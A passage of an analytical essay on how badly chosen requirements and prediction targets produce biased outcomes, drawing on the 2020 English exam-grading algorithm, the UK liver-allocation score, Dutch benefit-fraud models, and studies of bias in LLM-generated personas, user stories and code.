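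At the insurer, the direction depends on how enrolment affects spending. Suppose the insurer retrains its model every year, and each new model ranks patients by their latest spending. In the first year, the sickest 200 patients in A, who cost 10,000 each, get all the places. The sickest patients in B cost 6,000 each and get none.

| Effect of enrolment on spending | Sickest in A, next year | Sickest in B, next year | Who gets the next 200 places |
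|---|---|---|---|
| Rises by 10% | 11,000 | 6,000 | A |
| Falls by 20% | 8,000 | 6,000 | A |
| Falls by 50% | 5,000 | 6,000 | B |

If enrolment raises spending, the gap widens. If it lowers spending by less than 40%, the gap narrows but group A keeps the places. If it lowers spending by more than 40%, the order reverses, and the patients in A lose the help that was keeping their costs down. If their spending then returns to 10,000, they get the places back a year later. The two groups are equally ill throughout, so differences in need don't explain any of these changes.

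Evidence from real programmes doesn't settle the loop's direction. CBO, the US Congress's budget office, reviewed 34 programmes in Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for older people. In nearly every one, spending stayed the same or rose once the organisations' fees were included. The accountant's rule for adding up payments could therefore determine the loop's direction. *Impactability Modeling for Reducing Medicare Accountable Care Organization Payments and Hospital Events* describes another case-management programme, in which enrolment made no difference to payments overall. But among the patients expected to benefit most, payments fell by about $1.15 million for every 100 enrolled, so the direction can differ between patients in the same programme.

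Obermeyer and colleagues did not study retraining. Any feedback loop through the hospital they studied was probably weak, since the manufacturer had trained the software on national data and the programme enrolled only 1.3% of the sample.

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) gives a better-developed model of such a loop. It describes one officer and two areas, represented by coloured balls in an urn. Each day the officer draws a ball, patrols the area of that colour and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime, another ball of the same colour goes in. If a patrol finds a crime 10% of the time in area A and 11% in area B, then in the long run all patrols go to B, although B has only 52% of the crime.

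That result assumes that patrols are the only source of data. Residents also report crimes, wherever the officer happens to be. Let $w$ be the weight of the crimes that patrols discover, $1 - w$ the weight of residents' reports, and $\lambda_A$ and $\lambda_B$ the true crime rates. The long-run share of patrols in A, $x$, then solves

$$w(\lambda_B - \lambda_A)x^2 - \left[w(\lambda_B - \lambda_A) + (1-w)(\lambda_A + \lambda_B)\right]x + (1-w)\lambda_A = 0.$$

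If patrol data carries 95% of the weight and residents' reports carry the rest, area A gets 29% of patrols. If the two are weighted equally, it gets 46.4%, while its fair share would be 47.6%. Ensign and colleagues are right that reports weaken the loop without removing it, but with equal weights very little of it remains. Another assumption in the model is that residents of both areas report crime in proportion to how much there is.

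*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) tested for racial bias using arrest data from a randomised trial in Los Angeles. According to CPO Magazine's *Does Predictive Policing Really Result in Biased Arrests?*, it found no statistically significant evidence of such bias. That is evidence against a large, immediate effect. But the trial compared predictive patrols with ordinary ones, so it could not detect a bias that both share, and a slow feedback loop might take longer than a trial to develop. R Street's *What Works in American Policing* notes that a 2015 study of field trials in Los Angeles and Kent was written partly by people with a financial stake in PredPol, whose software they were testing.

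People can also leave the data. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes how groups with low admission rates may stop applying and non-native speakers may stop using products that work badly for them. The average error can then fall because the people for whom the system made the largest errors have left.

### New uses and purchased systems

A requirement can be sound for one purpose and biased for another. If the insurer's finance department had commissioned the spending model to plan next year's budget, spending would have been the right target. Using the same predictions to choose patients for the care programme would then introduce bias, even if the code stayed the same.

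Suresh and Guttag call this deployment bias, a mismatch between the problem a model was meant to solve and the way people use it. Their example is software that predicts whether a person will commit another crime, which some courts have used to help decide sentence lengths. Good predictions of reoffending do not show how long anyone should spend in prison. A mismatch can also arise because developers often test a model as if it acted alone, when in practice a judge interprets its score. Tantalaki and colleagues mention the opposite case, where a tool built to assist people ends up making the decisions.

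Buying software makes such mismatches harder to see. A hospital asks for a product that finds patients with complex needs, and the manufacturer offers one described in the same words. The manufacturer may have written "predict total cost" in its own specification, but the hospital never reads it. The manufacturer can then show that its cost predictions are accurate, and the hospital can show that the software produces a list every month, without either noticing the mismatch.

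In the American case, the manufacturer chose the target and the hospital set the cut-offs, and these two decisions determined who got help. Outside researchers usually can't reconstruct the manufacturer's decision, because companies keep their training data and objectives secret. The manufacturer's choice can also reach many buyers. By industry estimates, commercial risk-prediction tools of this kind cover about 200 million people in the United States each year.

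A new version does not necessarily lead anyone to re-examine the requirement. *Implementation and Updating of Clinical Prediction Models*, a systematic review, found signs that many clinical models in use lack a strategy for updating. Even a hospital with a strategy could install each new version and repeat the original accuracy test without learning what the software predicts.

### Do later stages always pass the bias on?

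People at later stages can correct an early mistake, at least partly. The doctors at the American hospital could see patients' records and were free to choose whom to enroll, but the share of Black patients they enrolled was not significantly different from what random choice among patients with similar scores would have produced.

Technical corrections have had some success. *Understanding racial bias in health using the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey data* (2019) trained models on public American data to predict who would have high medical expenses, and the models inherited the racial bias in spending. Simple corrections reduced the difference in health between Black and White people in the top tenth of predictions without replacing high expenses as the target.

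The insurer could make a similar correction by ranking A and B separately and giving each group 100 places. All 200 places would then go to patients with 10 units of need. But if some patients in both groups spend less because they live far from a hospital, they would still lose places to equally sick patients who live nearby, and a report comparing A with B would show no disparity. Black and colleagues warn that late fixes of this kind can create an "illusion of fairness" while hiding the real problem.

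They also describe an attempt to correct a system already in use. In 2020 the lender Upstart agreed with the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, to let a law firm investigate its model for racial discrimination. The investigators ruled out methods that adjust a model by race, apparently for legal reasons, and instead tried many combinations of input data. They found a less discriminatory model that performed somewhat worse, but the search took so long that Upstart had already updated its own model by then.

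Retraining does not always amplify a bias. *Data Feedback Loops* (2022) studied models that learn from data containing their own earlier outputs. Suppose 60% of the cooks in a set of pictures are women. A model that always gives the most likely answer may label every cook a woman, and its successor would learn from those labels. If the model instead answers "woman" about 60% of the time, it passes on roughly the original proportion, whether or not that proportion was fair. The paper derives limits on how far bias can grow when a model's outputs match the proportions in its training data, and its experiments with images and language support those limits.

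The evidence therefore indicates that bias tends to persist but does not have to. Obermeyer and colleagues measured how a target affected scores, the programme's list and doctors' decisions, and the manufacturer confirmed the bias in the scores on national data. They did not observe how the manufacturer came to choose cost, or measure how missing the programme affected patients' health. Passi and Barocas watched a company choose a target, but its model never went into use. The evidence on how targets are chosen and the evidence on their later effects thus come from different systems, and the evidence for a loop back into training comes mainly from models and simulations. In a survey of work on fairness, Black and colleagues found that most of it concerned statistical modelling, while problem formulation, deployment and monitoring had received much less attention.

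## What do documented public systems show?

Private companies rarely publish the decisions behind their prediction targets, but public bodies sometimes have to explain what they required of a system and what happened to the people affected. Four European systems are documented in this way, some much more fully than others: England's exam grading in 2020, the UK's score for allocating donated livers, the Dutch tax authority's risk model for childcare benefits, and Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model.

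Only the two Dutch systems used machine learning. England's exam regulator applied a fixed formula. The liver score uses statistical models of survival, and its weights stay the same until the operator revises them. Fixed rules are still useful for studying requirements bias, because anyone who has the formula can change one term and work out who gains and who loses.

### England's 2020 exam grades

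In March 2020 the British government cancelled that summer's exams because of covid-19, including A levels, which most students take at 18 and which decide many university places. According to the education department's statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025), the government's main aim was to let students move on to the next stage of their lives. On 31 March the Secretary of State for Education formally directed Ofqual, the exam regulator, to standardise results across schools and, as far as possible, to keep the distribution of grades similar to that of previous years.

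Officials had reasons for that requirement. If grades rose sharply, employers and universities might distrust them, and students from other years would look worse by comparison. The department knew from the start that calculated grades could never be completely fair to everyone. But in March its officials worried more about teachers underrating disadvantaged students and students from some ethnic minorities than about a statistical model.

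Ofqual's chair, Roger Taylor, told MPs at a hearing that Ofqual had first advised holding socially distanced exams and, failing that, delaying them (House of Commons Education Committee, *The Impact of Covid-19 on education and children's services*, 2020). The minister chose calculated grades instead, and Ofqual then designed the algorithm.

The harm came from the minister's and Ofqual's decisions combined. The minister required a national distribution of grades. Ofqual could in principle have met that requirement by lowering all teachers' grades by a similar amount, but then students with cautious teachers would have lost out to students with generous ones. Instead, it tied each school's grades to its own past results.

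Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) sets out the method. Teachers gave every student a grade and a place in a rank order. For each school and subject, the formula then predicted the share of students who would get grade $k$ or better:

$$P_k = c_k + r\,(q_k - p_k).$$

Here $c_k$ is the share of the school's past students who reached that grade. $q_k$ and $p_k$ are the shares that national data would predict from earlier exam results, for this year's students and past students respectively. The weight $r$ is lower when many students' earlier results are missing. Exam boards assigned the predicted grades in the teachers' rank order, and a final national adjustment moved some students close to a grade boundary. In a large class, the grades that teachers proposed did not affect the prediction.

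Suppose none of a school's last 60 chemistry students got an A*, the top grade. This year's class of 20 has slightly better earlier results, so $q$ is 4%, $p$ is 3% and $r$ is 1. The formula predicts that 1% of the class, or 0.2 students, will get an A*. The best student therefore gets an A, however good their work is, unless the final adjustment raises the grade.

Small classes followed a different rule, because no statistical model can reliably predict the results of a handful of students. Ofqual measured class size with an average of this year's entry and the total for the past years:

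$$\bar{n} = \frac{2}{1/n_{\text{now}} + 1/n_{\text{past}}}.$$

When $\bar{n}$ was below 5, students got their teachers' grades. Above 15, Ofqual applied the formula in full, and in between it mixed the two. A school with 8 students this year and 24 in the past years has $\bar{n} = 12$, so its teachers' grades carry 30% of the weight.

Teachers' grades were generous and would have put 37.7% of A-level grades at A or above, compared with 25.2% in 2019. Ofqual expected small classes to benefit, and considered marking down larger classes to keep the national total steady. It decided not to, because that would have penalised students in the larger classes, and the final share at A or above rose to 27.6%.

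The exception favoured some subjects over others. About 72% of the schools and colleges offering Latin had classes small enough to keep their teachers' grades, compared with 9% of those offering maths. Among students with known earlier results, the share with an A* exceeded the statistical prediction by 19.2 percentage points in Latin and 0.2 points in maths.

It also favoured private schools, as Taylor acknowledged to the committee. The table uses Ofqual's figures for the main types of school and college.

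| Type | A or above, 2019 | A or above, 2020 | Change | Change at C or above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent (private) | 43.9% | 48.6% | +4.7 | +2.3 |
| Selective state | 36.0% | 37.2% | +1.2 | +0.2 |
| Academy | 23.6% | 25.3% | +1.7 | +1.9 |
| Comprehensive | 19.8% | 21.8% | +2.0 | +2.5 |
| Sixth-form and further education colleges | 20.5% | 20.8% | +0.3 | +0.3 |

Private schools gained most at the top grades, and colleges, which often have large classes, gained least. At grade C or above, comprehensives did slightly better than private schools. Some of these differences may reflect changes in who took the exams, since results for each type of school vary a little every year.

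#### Ofqual's defence

Taylor argued that standardised grades were fairer than the alternative, because teachers' unadjusted grades would have given private schools a bigger advantage. Ofqual also compared results by sex, ethnicity, deprivation and other characteristics, and found no evidence that the process had introduced bias.

That second finding is weaker than it sounds. Ofqual checked whether the relationship between students' backgrounds and their grades had changed since 2018 and 2019, but the formula reproduced schools' past results, so gaps between schools were bound to stay much the same. The analysis also left out maths, the largest A-level subject, because its new syllabus was too recent. A comparison of group averages cannot detect a strong student whose grade was lowered because of their school's past results.

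Robert Halfon, the committee's chair, cited different figures, which showed that at grade C and above the algorithm had reduced teachers' grades by 10.42 percentage points for students from poorer backgrounds and by 8.34 points for those from richer ones. Ofqual replied that the final grade matters, not the size of the cut. This reply is reasonable, because the research Ofqual reviewed suggests that teachers generally overestimate disadvantaged students more often, so the larger cut may only have corrected a larger overestimate.

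Ofqual knew that outliers, such as high-achieving students at low-performing schools, would be at risk. An MP at the hearing put them at about 0.2% of young people. Taylor said that legal advice had ruled out extra rules for them as arbitrary, so Ofqual relied on appeals. But the minister's direction had asked for appeals about whether exam boards had used the right data and applied the process correctly, so a student could challenge a mistake in applying the formula but not the formula itself. Ofqual later issued guidance that let outliers appeal.

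Students at improving schools faced a similar problem. Ofqual ignored trends because they rarely last. In an earlier analysis of GCSEs, the exams taken at 16, only 0.8% of schools had beaten the national change two years in a row. Ignoring trends was sensible for predicting results at the average school, but it did not help students at the few schools that really were improving. HEPI's *Halfon right* reports that the Sutton Trust, an education charity, had criticised the decision in evidence to Parliament.

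Consultation did not prevent these problems. Of those who responded, 89% supported Ofqual's aims and 54% agreed with giving more weight to statistics than to teachers' grades, but they were judging principles before anyone could see which students would lose a grade.

#### Missing exams as a rival explanation

Without exams, any method would have given many students the wrong grade. In tests on 2019 data, the model was accurate to within one grade for more than 90% of students in 51 of 55 A-level subjects, but a one-grade error can lose a student a university place. Taylor gave the example of 1,000 students who each have an 80% chance of an A. In a normal year, 200 of them would miss it. Their exam answers would determine which 200, but the formula had to select them using their school's history and their teachers' rankings.

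According to the Office for Statistics Regulation's *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence*, all four UK nations had combined teachers' grades and rankings with past results, and Taylor told the committee that none had won public confidence. The lack of exams therefore explains why there were so many errors, but not why a top student was less likely to be misgraded in a Latin class of four than in a chemistry class of 20 at a school with a poor record.

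Students received their results on 13 August, and 39.1% of A-level grades were lower than teachers had proposed. Four days later the government dropped the algorithm. Students kept the higher of the teacher's grade and the calculated grade (FE News, *Summer 2020 results analysis*, 2020).

Ofqual has legal duties to maintain standards and to promote public confidence. In its 2025 statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, Ofqual accepts that these duties sometimes conflict. It says its role is then to explain the unpopular results, but in August 2020 explanation was not enough to maintain public confidence.

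Replacing the algorithm's results with teachers' grades helped students whom the algorithm had held back, but it probably also widened a social gap that the algorithm had limited. Dix, a computing researcher, cites a University College London survey which found that the switch raised results 15% more for pupils with graduate parents.

### The UK liver-allocation score

Far fewer people donate livers than need them. Until 2018, UK hospitals received livers according to geographic zones and gave them to the patients they judged to be in greatest need. In *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, Allen, Taylor and colleagues describe the national scheme that replaced this system, which offers most livers to the patients who are expected to benefit most.

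NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that runs the scheme, defines the score for that benefit as a patient's estimated five-year survival after a transplant minus their estimated five-year survival on the waiting list. It developed the score with liver specialists and statisticians.

The following invented example shows why the limit matters. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that everyone knows exactly how long each patient will live.

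| | Patient aged 30 | Patient aged 65 |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life without a transplant | 3 | 1 |
| Years of life with a transplant | 35 | 12 |
| Total years gained | 32 | 11 |
| Years gained within the first five | 2 | 4 |

The 30-year-old would gain almost three times as much life, but the 65-year-old gets twice the score. If $T_0$ is how long a patient would live without a transplant and $T_1$ how long with one, the score is

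$$\min(5, T_1) - \min(5, T_0).$$

For any patient who would live at least five years with a new liver and less than five without one, this is $5 - T_0$. The decades a young person could expect after those five years add nothing to the score, while a longer expected survival on the waiting list lowers it. If both patients in the example would live exactly one year without a transplant, both would score 4 despite their different ages.

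In *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, Narayanan, Wang and colleagues make the stronger claim that some younger patients seemingly cannot get a transplant no matter how ill they are. The five-year limit would produce that result only if the survival model also overestimated how long very ill young people can wait. Otherwise, a young patient with a few weeks to live should score close to five.

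Some evidence suggests that the estimates were a problem. Staff got unexpected results when they updated them, and NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* describes their investigation of the registration year used as the model's baseline. In spring 2021 the scheme's advisory group agreed to change the baseline from the earliest year to the most recent group, patients registered from 2013 to 2016. If survival on the waiting list had changed since the earlier year, the score would have subtracted the wrong amount. Better data can correct that kind of error, but even perfect data would not remove the five-year limit.

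The best defence of the score is that, after the change, short-term deaths among waiting patients fell and death rates evened out across age groups. Attia, Webb and colleagues (2024) report both results in *Effect of recipient age on prioritisation for liver transplantation in the UK*, along with a shift in livers from younger to older patients. A doctor who most wants to prevent deaths on the list could reasonably call the change a success. The results fit less well with the aim that Attia and colleagues attribute to the algorithm, gaining as many years of life as possible.

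A longer limit would also have drawbacks. Estimating survival over 20 years requires data from patients who had transplants at least 20 years ago, when treatment was different. A longer limit would also move livers back from older patients to younger ones, so choosing the number of years is partly a decision about fairness between ages. Allen and colleagues simulated who would have received livers under three different scoring rules, using patients whose records were not used to build the models. The same approach could show how much of the age difference comes from the limit. The score was still in use when Narayanan and colleagues wrote, and they ask whether it can be fixed or whether health systems should avoid algorithms for this decision.

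### The Dutch childcare-benefits model

The Dutch tax authority wanted to catch inaccurate and possibly fraudulent childcare benefit claims early. It used a risk classification model, described in Amnesty International's *Xenophobic machines* (2021), to score applications by how likely they were to contain errors. One input was whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship. Applicants without it received higher risk scores, as DutchNews.nl (2021) reported from Amnesty's research.

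Amnesty argues that this input shows that the people who designed or used the model assumed some nationalities were more likely to commit fraud. But the model also learned from data. Equinet, a network of European equality bodies, describes it as a self-learning algorithm that treated foreign nationality as a risk factor. The designers of such a model decide whether it can use nationality, and training determines how much weight nationality gets. If inspectors had previously concentrated on foreign parents, the records would contain more of those parents' mistakes, and the model could learn to rate foreign parents as high risk.

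The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that the Dutch tax authority used nationality data to fight organised fraud, and that the Dutch data protection regulator found this unnecessary and prohibited. The regulator also found that the authority had kept records of second nationalities that it should have deleted in 2014. NL Times' *Tax Authority discriminated against parents with dual nationality* (2020) reported that more than 1.4 million people were still registered in this way in May 2018. The regulator held that a second passport should play no role in a Dutch citizen's chance of getting benefits, so its objection did not depend on whether nationality helped to predict errors.

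Tens of thousands of parents faced false accusations of fraud and unjust demands to repay thousands of euros, according to DutchNews.nl's *Highest Dutch court accused of 'discrimination' after childcare benefits scandal* (2021). That figure covers the whole scandal, so it does not measure how many people the model harmed. A risk score can lead to an investigation, but officials made the accusations and demanded the money. The country's highest administrative court then upheld judgments against parents, and the head of the data protection regulator accused it of discrimination for doing so.

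The authority also kept a blacklist of suspected fraudsters. According to an article in the AI Incident Database, being on the blacklist raised a parent's risk score, and an audit found that officials had focused on people with "a non-Western appearance". Even if citizenship had been removed from the model, officials' suspicions could therefore still have affected the score through the blacklist.

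The government of Mark Rutte resigned over the scandal, and in December 2021 the regulator fined the tax authority €2.75 million. The tax authority said it had deleted all the dual-nationality data by mid-2020 and had stopped using them in the model before then. In May 2026 a state commission on discrimination and racism urged the government to stop using large-scale data analysis to profile people for fraud, according to NL Times' *Commission cites discrimination risks in data-driven fraud profiling, urges a halt* (2026).

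### Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model

Amsterdam tried to avoid such a scandal. From 2021 the city worked on Smart Check, a model to help decide which welfare applications needed investigation. Officials aimed from the outset to prevent fraud while treating applicants fairly and protecting their rights.

The city's entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register, a public list of government algorithms, says that Smart Check learned from historical data and used 15 pieces of information. It also claims that the model treated groups more equally than existing practice did on almost all sensitive characteristics, including age, country of birth and nationality, and that it was better than a member of staff at picking out the applications worth investigating. The city promised to decide after a pilot whether the new method was better for residents.

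The city revised the model after early tests showed bias. In the pilot, which used real applications, some biases remained, including one against women, and the city scrapped the system. This account comes from the Rainforest Journalism Fund's description of an investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper *Trouw*. The journalists report that the model was neither fair nor effective in the pilot, which undermined both of the city's reasons for wanting it.

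The bias may have moved from one group to another. According to The Digital Speaker's *Amsterdam's AI Welfare Dream Just Became a Nightmare*, the model at first wrongly targeted migrants and men, and later Dutch nationals and women, even though the city had reweighted the training data to correct the bias. This commentator's blog is weaker evidence than the investigation, but its account of women matches the investigation's.

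A model can pass a fairness test on old files and still fail on new applicants. Suppose it flags anyone whose bank statements are incomplete. In the old files, 20% of honest men and 20% of honest women have incomplete statements, so the model passes. The new applicants include more women who have recently left a shared account, and 30% of the honest women have incomplete statements. The model now wrongly flags women one and a half times as often as men.

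Small pilots can also be misleading. If a city sees those rates among 100 honest men and 100 honest women, the gap is 10 percentage points, but the 95% interval runs from about −2 to 22. With 1,000 of each, it runs from about 6 to 14. A fairness requirement should therefore state how large a gap is acceptable and how many cases the test needs.

Amsterdam's experience suggests that specifying fairness early does not guarantee that a team will find a model that meets the requirement, or that a correction for one group will leave the others unharmed. Conflicts between fairness metrics can make the task harder. The early commitment did give the city a reason to test the model on real applications and to stop when it failed. Rotterdam, by contrast, told Lighthouse Reports for *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* that it had never run code designed to test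 whether its own fraud model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups.

The aim of fairness also applied only to how Smart Check chose people to investigate, and left open whether a city should use predictions to choose them at all. The Dutch commission's call for a halt concerns that second question, which a better fairness metric would not answer.

### Where the requirement explains the harm

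One way to compare the four systems is to ask again whether the harm would remain with perfect data and an error-free model.

| System | Method | Requirement at issue | Set by | Would the harm remain? | Latest status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam grades | Fixed formula | Match each school's past results | Minister (national distribution) and Ofqual (school level) | Yes, with perfect records of past results | Abandoned in August 2020 |
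| Liver score | Statistical survival models | Count only five years of survival | NHS Blood and Transplant and its advisers | Yes, though perhaps to a lesser degree | In use when last criticised |
| Childcare benefits | Machine learning | Allow citizenship to affect risk | Tax authority | Partly, because officials' conduct also caused harm | Nationality data deleted by mid-2020 |
| Smart Check | Machine learning | Be fair and find cases worth investigating | City of Amsterdam | Probably not | Scrapped after the pilot |

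The exam grades are the clearest case. The requirement to match past results is enough to explain why a top student at a historically weak school could not get a top grade, and anyone can check this in the published formula. The requirement does not explain every wrong grade that summer, since any method that replaced exams would have produced many of them.

In liver allocation, the five-year limit alone is enough to cancel the advantage that younger patients would have if the score counted every year of life gained. Similarly, the American care-management algorithm would have favoured White patients even if it had predicted cost perfectly. It is still unclear how much of the actual shift towards older patients comes from the limit and how much from the survival estimates.

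In the Dutch scandal, the requirement was one cause among several. Allowing citizenship to affect the score was discriminatory in itself, but the false accusations and repayment demands also depended on officials who acted on suspicion and courts that upheld their decisions. In Amsterdam, the stated requirement was reasonable, but the model failed to meet it. A model that met it perfectly would not have flagged honest women, so the more likely causes are the training data, the applicants in the pilot or the corrections.

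### Why cases cannot show how common the problem is

These four systems became known for unusual reasons. Students across England received their grades on the same morning and soon learned how often the algorithm had overruled their teachers. The Dutch model drew attention because of a scandal that brought down a government. Amsterdam disclosed several versions of its model, along with data on real applicants, after a public records request.

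Most systems get much less scrutiny. France's social security agency, CNAF, confirmed to Lighthouse Reports that it had never audited its fraud model for bias. Without an audit, neither the agency nor anyone else can tell whether the model's requirements disadvantage some group.

Suppose a country runs 1,000 public AI systems and 50 of them have a biased requirement. If journalists report on only five systems, all from those 50, every documented case will involve a biased requirement, although only 5% of the systems have one. The same five articles could have appeared if 500 systems had one. Auditing a random sample of systems would help show how common biased requirements are, but collecting more scandals would not.

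Cases where a team acted responsibly are probably even harder to find. A city that quietly drops a model after a bad pilot has harmed few people and gives reporters little to investigate.

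## What changes when language models write requirements or fill their gaps?

Officials set the requirement at issue in each of those four public systems, so a parliamentary committee or a journalist could ask them to defend it. But a language model, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can supply a requirement that nobody chose. It builds text piece by piece, each time picking a likely continuation. If a request leaves something open, the model usually fills the gap with whatever its training made likely, and that part reads as smoothly as the parts the client specified.

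Teams use these models in three roles. At the outpatient clinic, a model could play a patient in an interview, filling in what patients are like. It could draft user stories after an interview with the manager, filling in which needs matter. It could also write the code that decides whom to call, filling in which facts about a person count toward that decision.

### Models that stand in for patients

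Suppose the clinic's analyst has no time to meet patients and asks a model for ten patient personas, without mentioning hearing or working hours. If the model fills in the most likely value for both in every persona, all ten can hear and are awake at ten in the morning. Each persona is believable, but an analyst who relies on the whole group will conclude that every patient can take a call.

In *The Personality Trap*, Amidei, Ferreira and colleagues (2026) tested what five models fill in when a request leaves out a person's background. They gave each model 826 sets of answers to a 24-question personality test and asked it to describe the people behind them, including their age, gender, race, religion and occupation. They repeated this ten times per model. The table shows the average results.

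| Model | Women | Men | Non-binary | White | Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 90.8% | 9.0% | 0.1% | 88.6% | 1.0% |
| GPT-4o | 25.7% | 44.8% | 29.2% | 99.0% | 0.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 87.8% | 8.9% | 3.2% | 62.0% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.0% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 22.0% | 77.9% | 0.0% | 99.1% | 0.0% |

The personas' average age was between 28 and 32. Most lived in big American cities and worked in highly educated fields such as finance, technology and research, and none was Muslim or Jewish. The models all produced young, educated and, for the most part, white personas, but gender differed between models. All the models received the same answers, so switching from GPT-3.5 to Llama 3.2 3B would change a clinic's personas from mostly women to all men.

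A description can also trigger a stereotype. The researchers changed the answers to give the highest possible score for "psychoticism", a trait associated with aggression and antisocial behaviour. The share of non-binary personas rose from 29% to 89% with GPT-4o and from 3% to 97% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, although the researchers knew of no research linking psychoticism to non-binary identity. An analyst who asks for "a patient who keeps missing appointments" might get a persona whose background is based on prejudice.

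This study involved no requirements work, and GPT-4o had generated the personality answers. Disability was not among the characteristics the models had to fill in, so the results don't show whether a set of generated patients would include a deaf person.

A team can avoid much of the skew by taking the personas' characteristics from the clinic's own records, but the model still has to supply their opinions. *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch* (2025) found that simulated opinions became more skewed as models wrote more of a persona's details. In a simulation of the 2024 US presidential election, the Democrats won every state with one type of generated persona. *The Empty Chair* (2025) reviews research finding that models predict some groups' survey answers reasonably well but do worse on minority views and may caricature people, though more detail about a person's life helps.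 *Understanding Down Syndrome Stereotypes in LLM-Based Personas* (2025) cites similar findings that personas that seem informative often rely on stereotypes. Simulated patients are therefore likely to be least reliable for the groups that a team most often fails to reach.

### Models that draft requirements

*Can LLMs Generate User Stories and Assess Their Quality?* (Quattrocchi, Pasquale and colleagues, 2025) is the largest test of drafting. It repeated an earlier experiment in which 30 students interviewed a fictitious customer about software for running a summer camp. This time 30 copies of a model did the interviewing, and another copy played the customer, answering from 53 reference user stories. Each interviewer asked two rounds of questions and then wrote up to 50 stories. Ten models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Grok Beta, three Claude models, two Gemini 1.5 models and two Llama 3.1 models) produced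 13,958 stories in total.

The students' stories closely matched 53% of the reference stories, while the models' stories matched between 58% (Llama 3.1 8B) and 96% (Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3 Opus). But stories from two copies of the same model overlapped more than stories from two students. On average, 98.6% of one student's stories had no close match among another's, compared with 44% to 75% for two copies of the same model.

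Some of that gap probably comes from differences in wording rather than content. Two students who interview the same customer about the same camp surely share more than 1.4% of their requirements. The researchers counted two stories as a match if their text-similarity score reached 0.8, and human judges found that 5 of 40 pairs scoring just below 0.8 meant the same thing. Stories from copies of one model match more easily because they share a writing style.

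Repetition matters most for unusual needs. Suppose each analyst has a 5% chance of asking whether every patient can use a phone. If 30 clinics each hire their own analyst, the chance that at least one asks is $1 - 0.95^{30}$, or 79%, and the other clinics can then copy the idea. If all 30 use the same model, and its copies vary only as much as three independent analysts would, the chance falls to $1 - 0.95^3$, or 14%. Each clinic's own analysis is as likely to include the question as before, but all 30 clinics are more likely to miss it together.

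Quattrocchi and colleagues measured the quality of the stories, not social bias. They checked whether stories were specific, clear and consistent and whether they gave a reason. The models' stories met the standard for acceptance less often than human ones. The receptionist's request for a daily list of forty patients to call would probably pass these checks. They also measured completeness against the 53 reference stories, so a model could not raise its score by writing a story about a need that all 53 had missed.

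No published study appears to have tested for social bias in requirements drafted by a language model. Researchers could do so by asking models to prioritise the shopping-mall stories that Ayoola and colleagues labelled as prosocial or antisocial. They could also give models interviews in which somebody mentions a deaf relative in passing, and count how often the resulting user stories include the relative's needs.

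### Models that turn an incomplete request into code

Suppose the clinic offers some patients free transport, and a manager asks a model to "write a function that decides whether a patient is eligible for free transport". The patient record contains distance from the clinic, ability to travel unaided, age and marital status. In this invented example, the model writes:

```python
def eligible(patient):
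    return (patient.distance_km > 5
            and patient.age >= 65
            and patient.marital_status != "married")
```

This code refuses a 40-year-old wheelchair user and an 80-year-old whose husband can't drive. It runs, and nothing in the request contradicts it. The missing requirement might have read: "A patient is eligible if they cannot travel unaided and live more than 3 km from the clinic. No other information about the patient may affect the result." A tester can check the second sentence by changing the patient's age or marital status and seeing whether the result changes. That test would not reveal that the 5 km limit was also a guess, and only somebody at the clinic can correct it.

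Rabbi, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code*, ran that kind of test on 343 programming tasks about matters such as social benefits, university admissions, health programmes and jobs. Each task lists facts about a person, some relevant and some demographic, and describes the decision in neutral words. The model writes the code, and test software runs it on people who are identical except for one demographic characteristic. If the answers differ, the program counts as biased. The code bias score is

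$$\text{CBS} = 100 \times \frac{N_b}{N_e},$$

where $N_e$ is the number of programs that ran and $N_b$ the number of those that were biased.

The scores were 28.3% for CodeLlama 70B, 36.3% for Claude 3 Haiku, 40.1% for Google's codechat-bison and 60.6% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. In one example, the code accepts journalism graduates as suitable journalists unless they are transgender.

Some biased programs are less clear-cut than that one. Of GPT-3.5's programs, 35% treated people differently by education, 33% by employment status and 31% by age, compared with 21% by gender and 19% by race. The benchmark treats age as relevant to licences and education as relevant to occupations, but the models weren't given the list of facts its creators considered relevant to each task. The score therefore measures how often a model's guess conflicts with a requirement that somebody had in mind but didn't write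 down, which makes it a good test of incomplete requests. It doesn't show that models guess worse than people do, because no human programmers attempted the tasks.

Models seem to handle the best-known kinds of bias better than others. *FairCoder* (Du, Huang et al., 2025) tested 11 models, including GPT-4o, and found less bias by gender and race than by age or family background. In college admissions, most models favoured applicants whose parents were rich or had PhDs. Nine of the 11 also scored worse when they wrote test cases than when they wrote functions. When asked for a high-risk HIV case, they often made up a Black man. A team that uses one model to write both the code and the tests may therefore get tests based on the same assumptions as the code.

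Asking for a machine learning system instead of simple rules makes the problem harder to see. Bui, Heilmann and colleagues (*From If-Statements to ML Pipelines*, 2026) asked ten models to write code that trains a predictor, for example of creditworthiness. On average, the models included sensitive attributes such as race among the predictor's inputs about 88% of the time, compared with about 59% when they wrote if-then rules. The models could tell relevant from irrelevant data. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, kept 89% of the sensitive attributes but only 11% of nonsense ones such as favourite colour. These figures measure how often the models used an attribute, which may or may not lead to unequal decisions once the predictor is trained.

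### Asking for fairness and saying what it means

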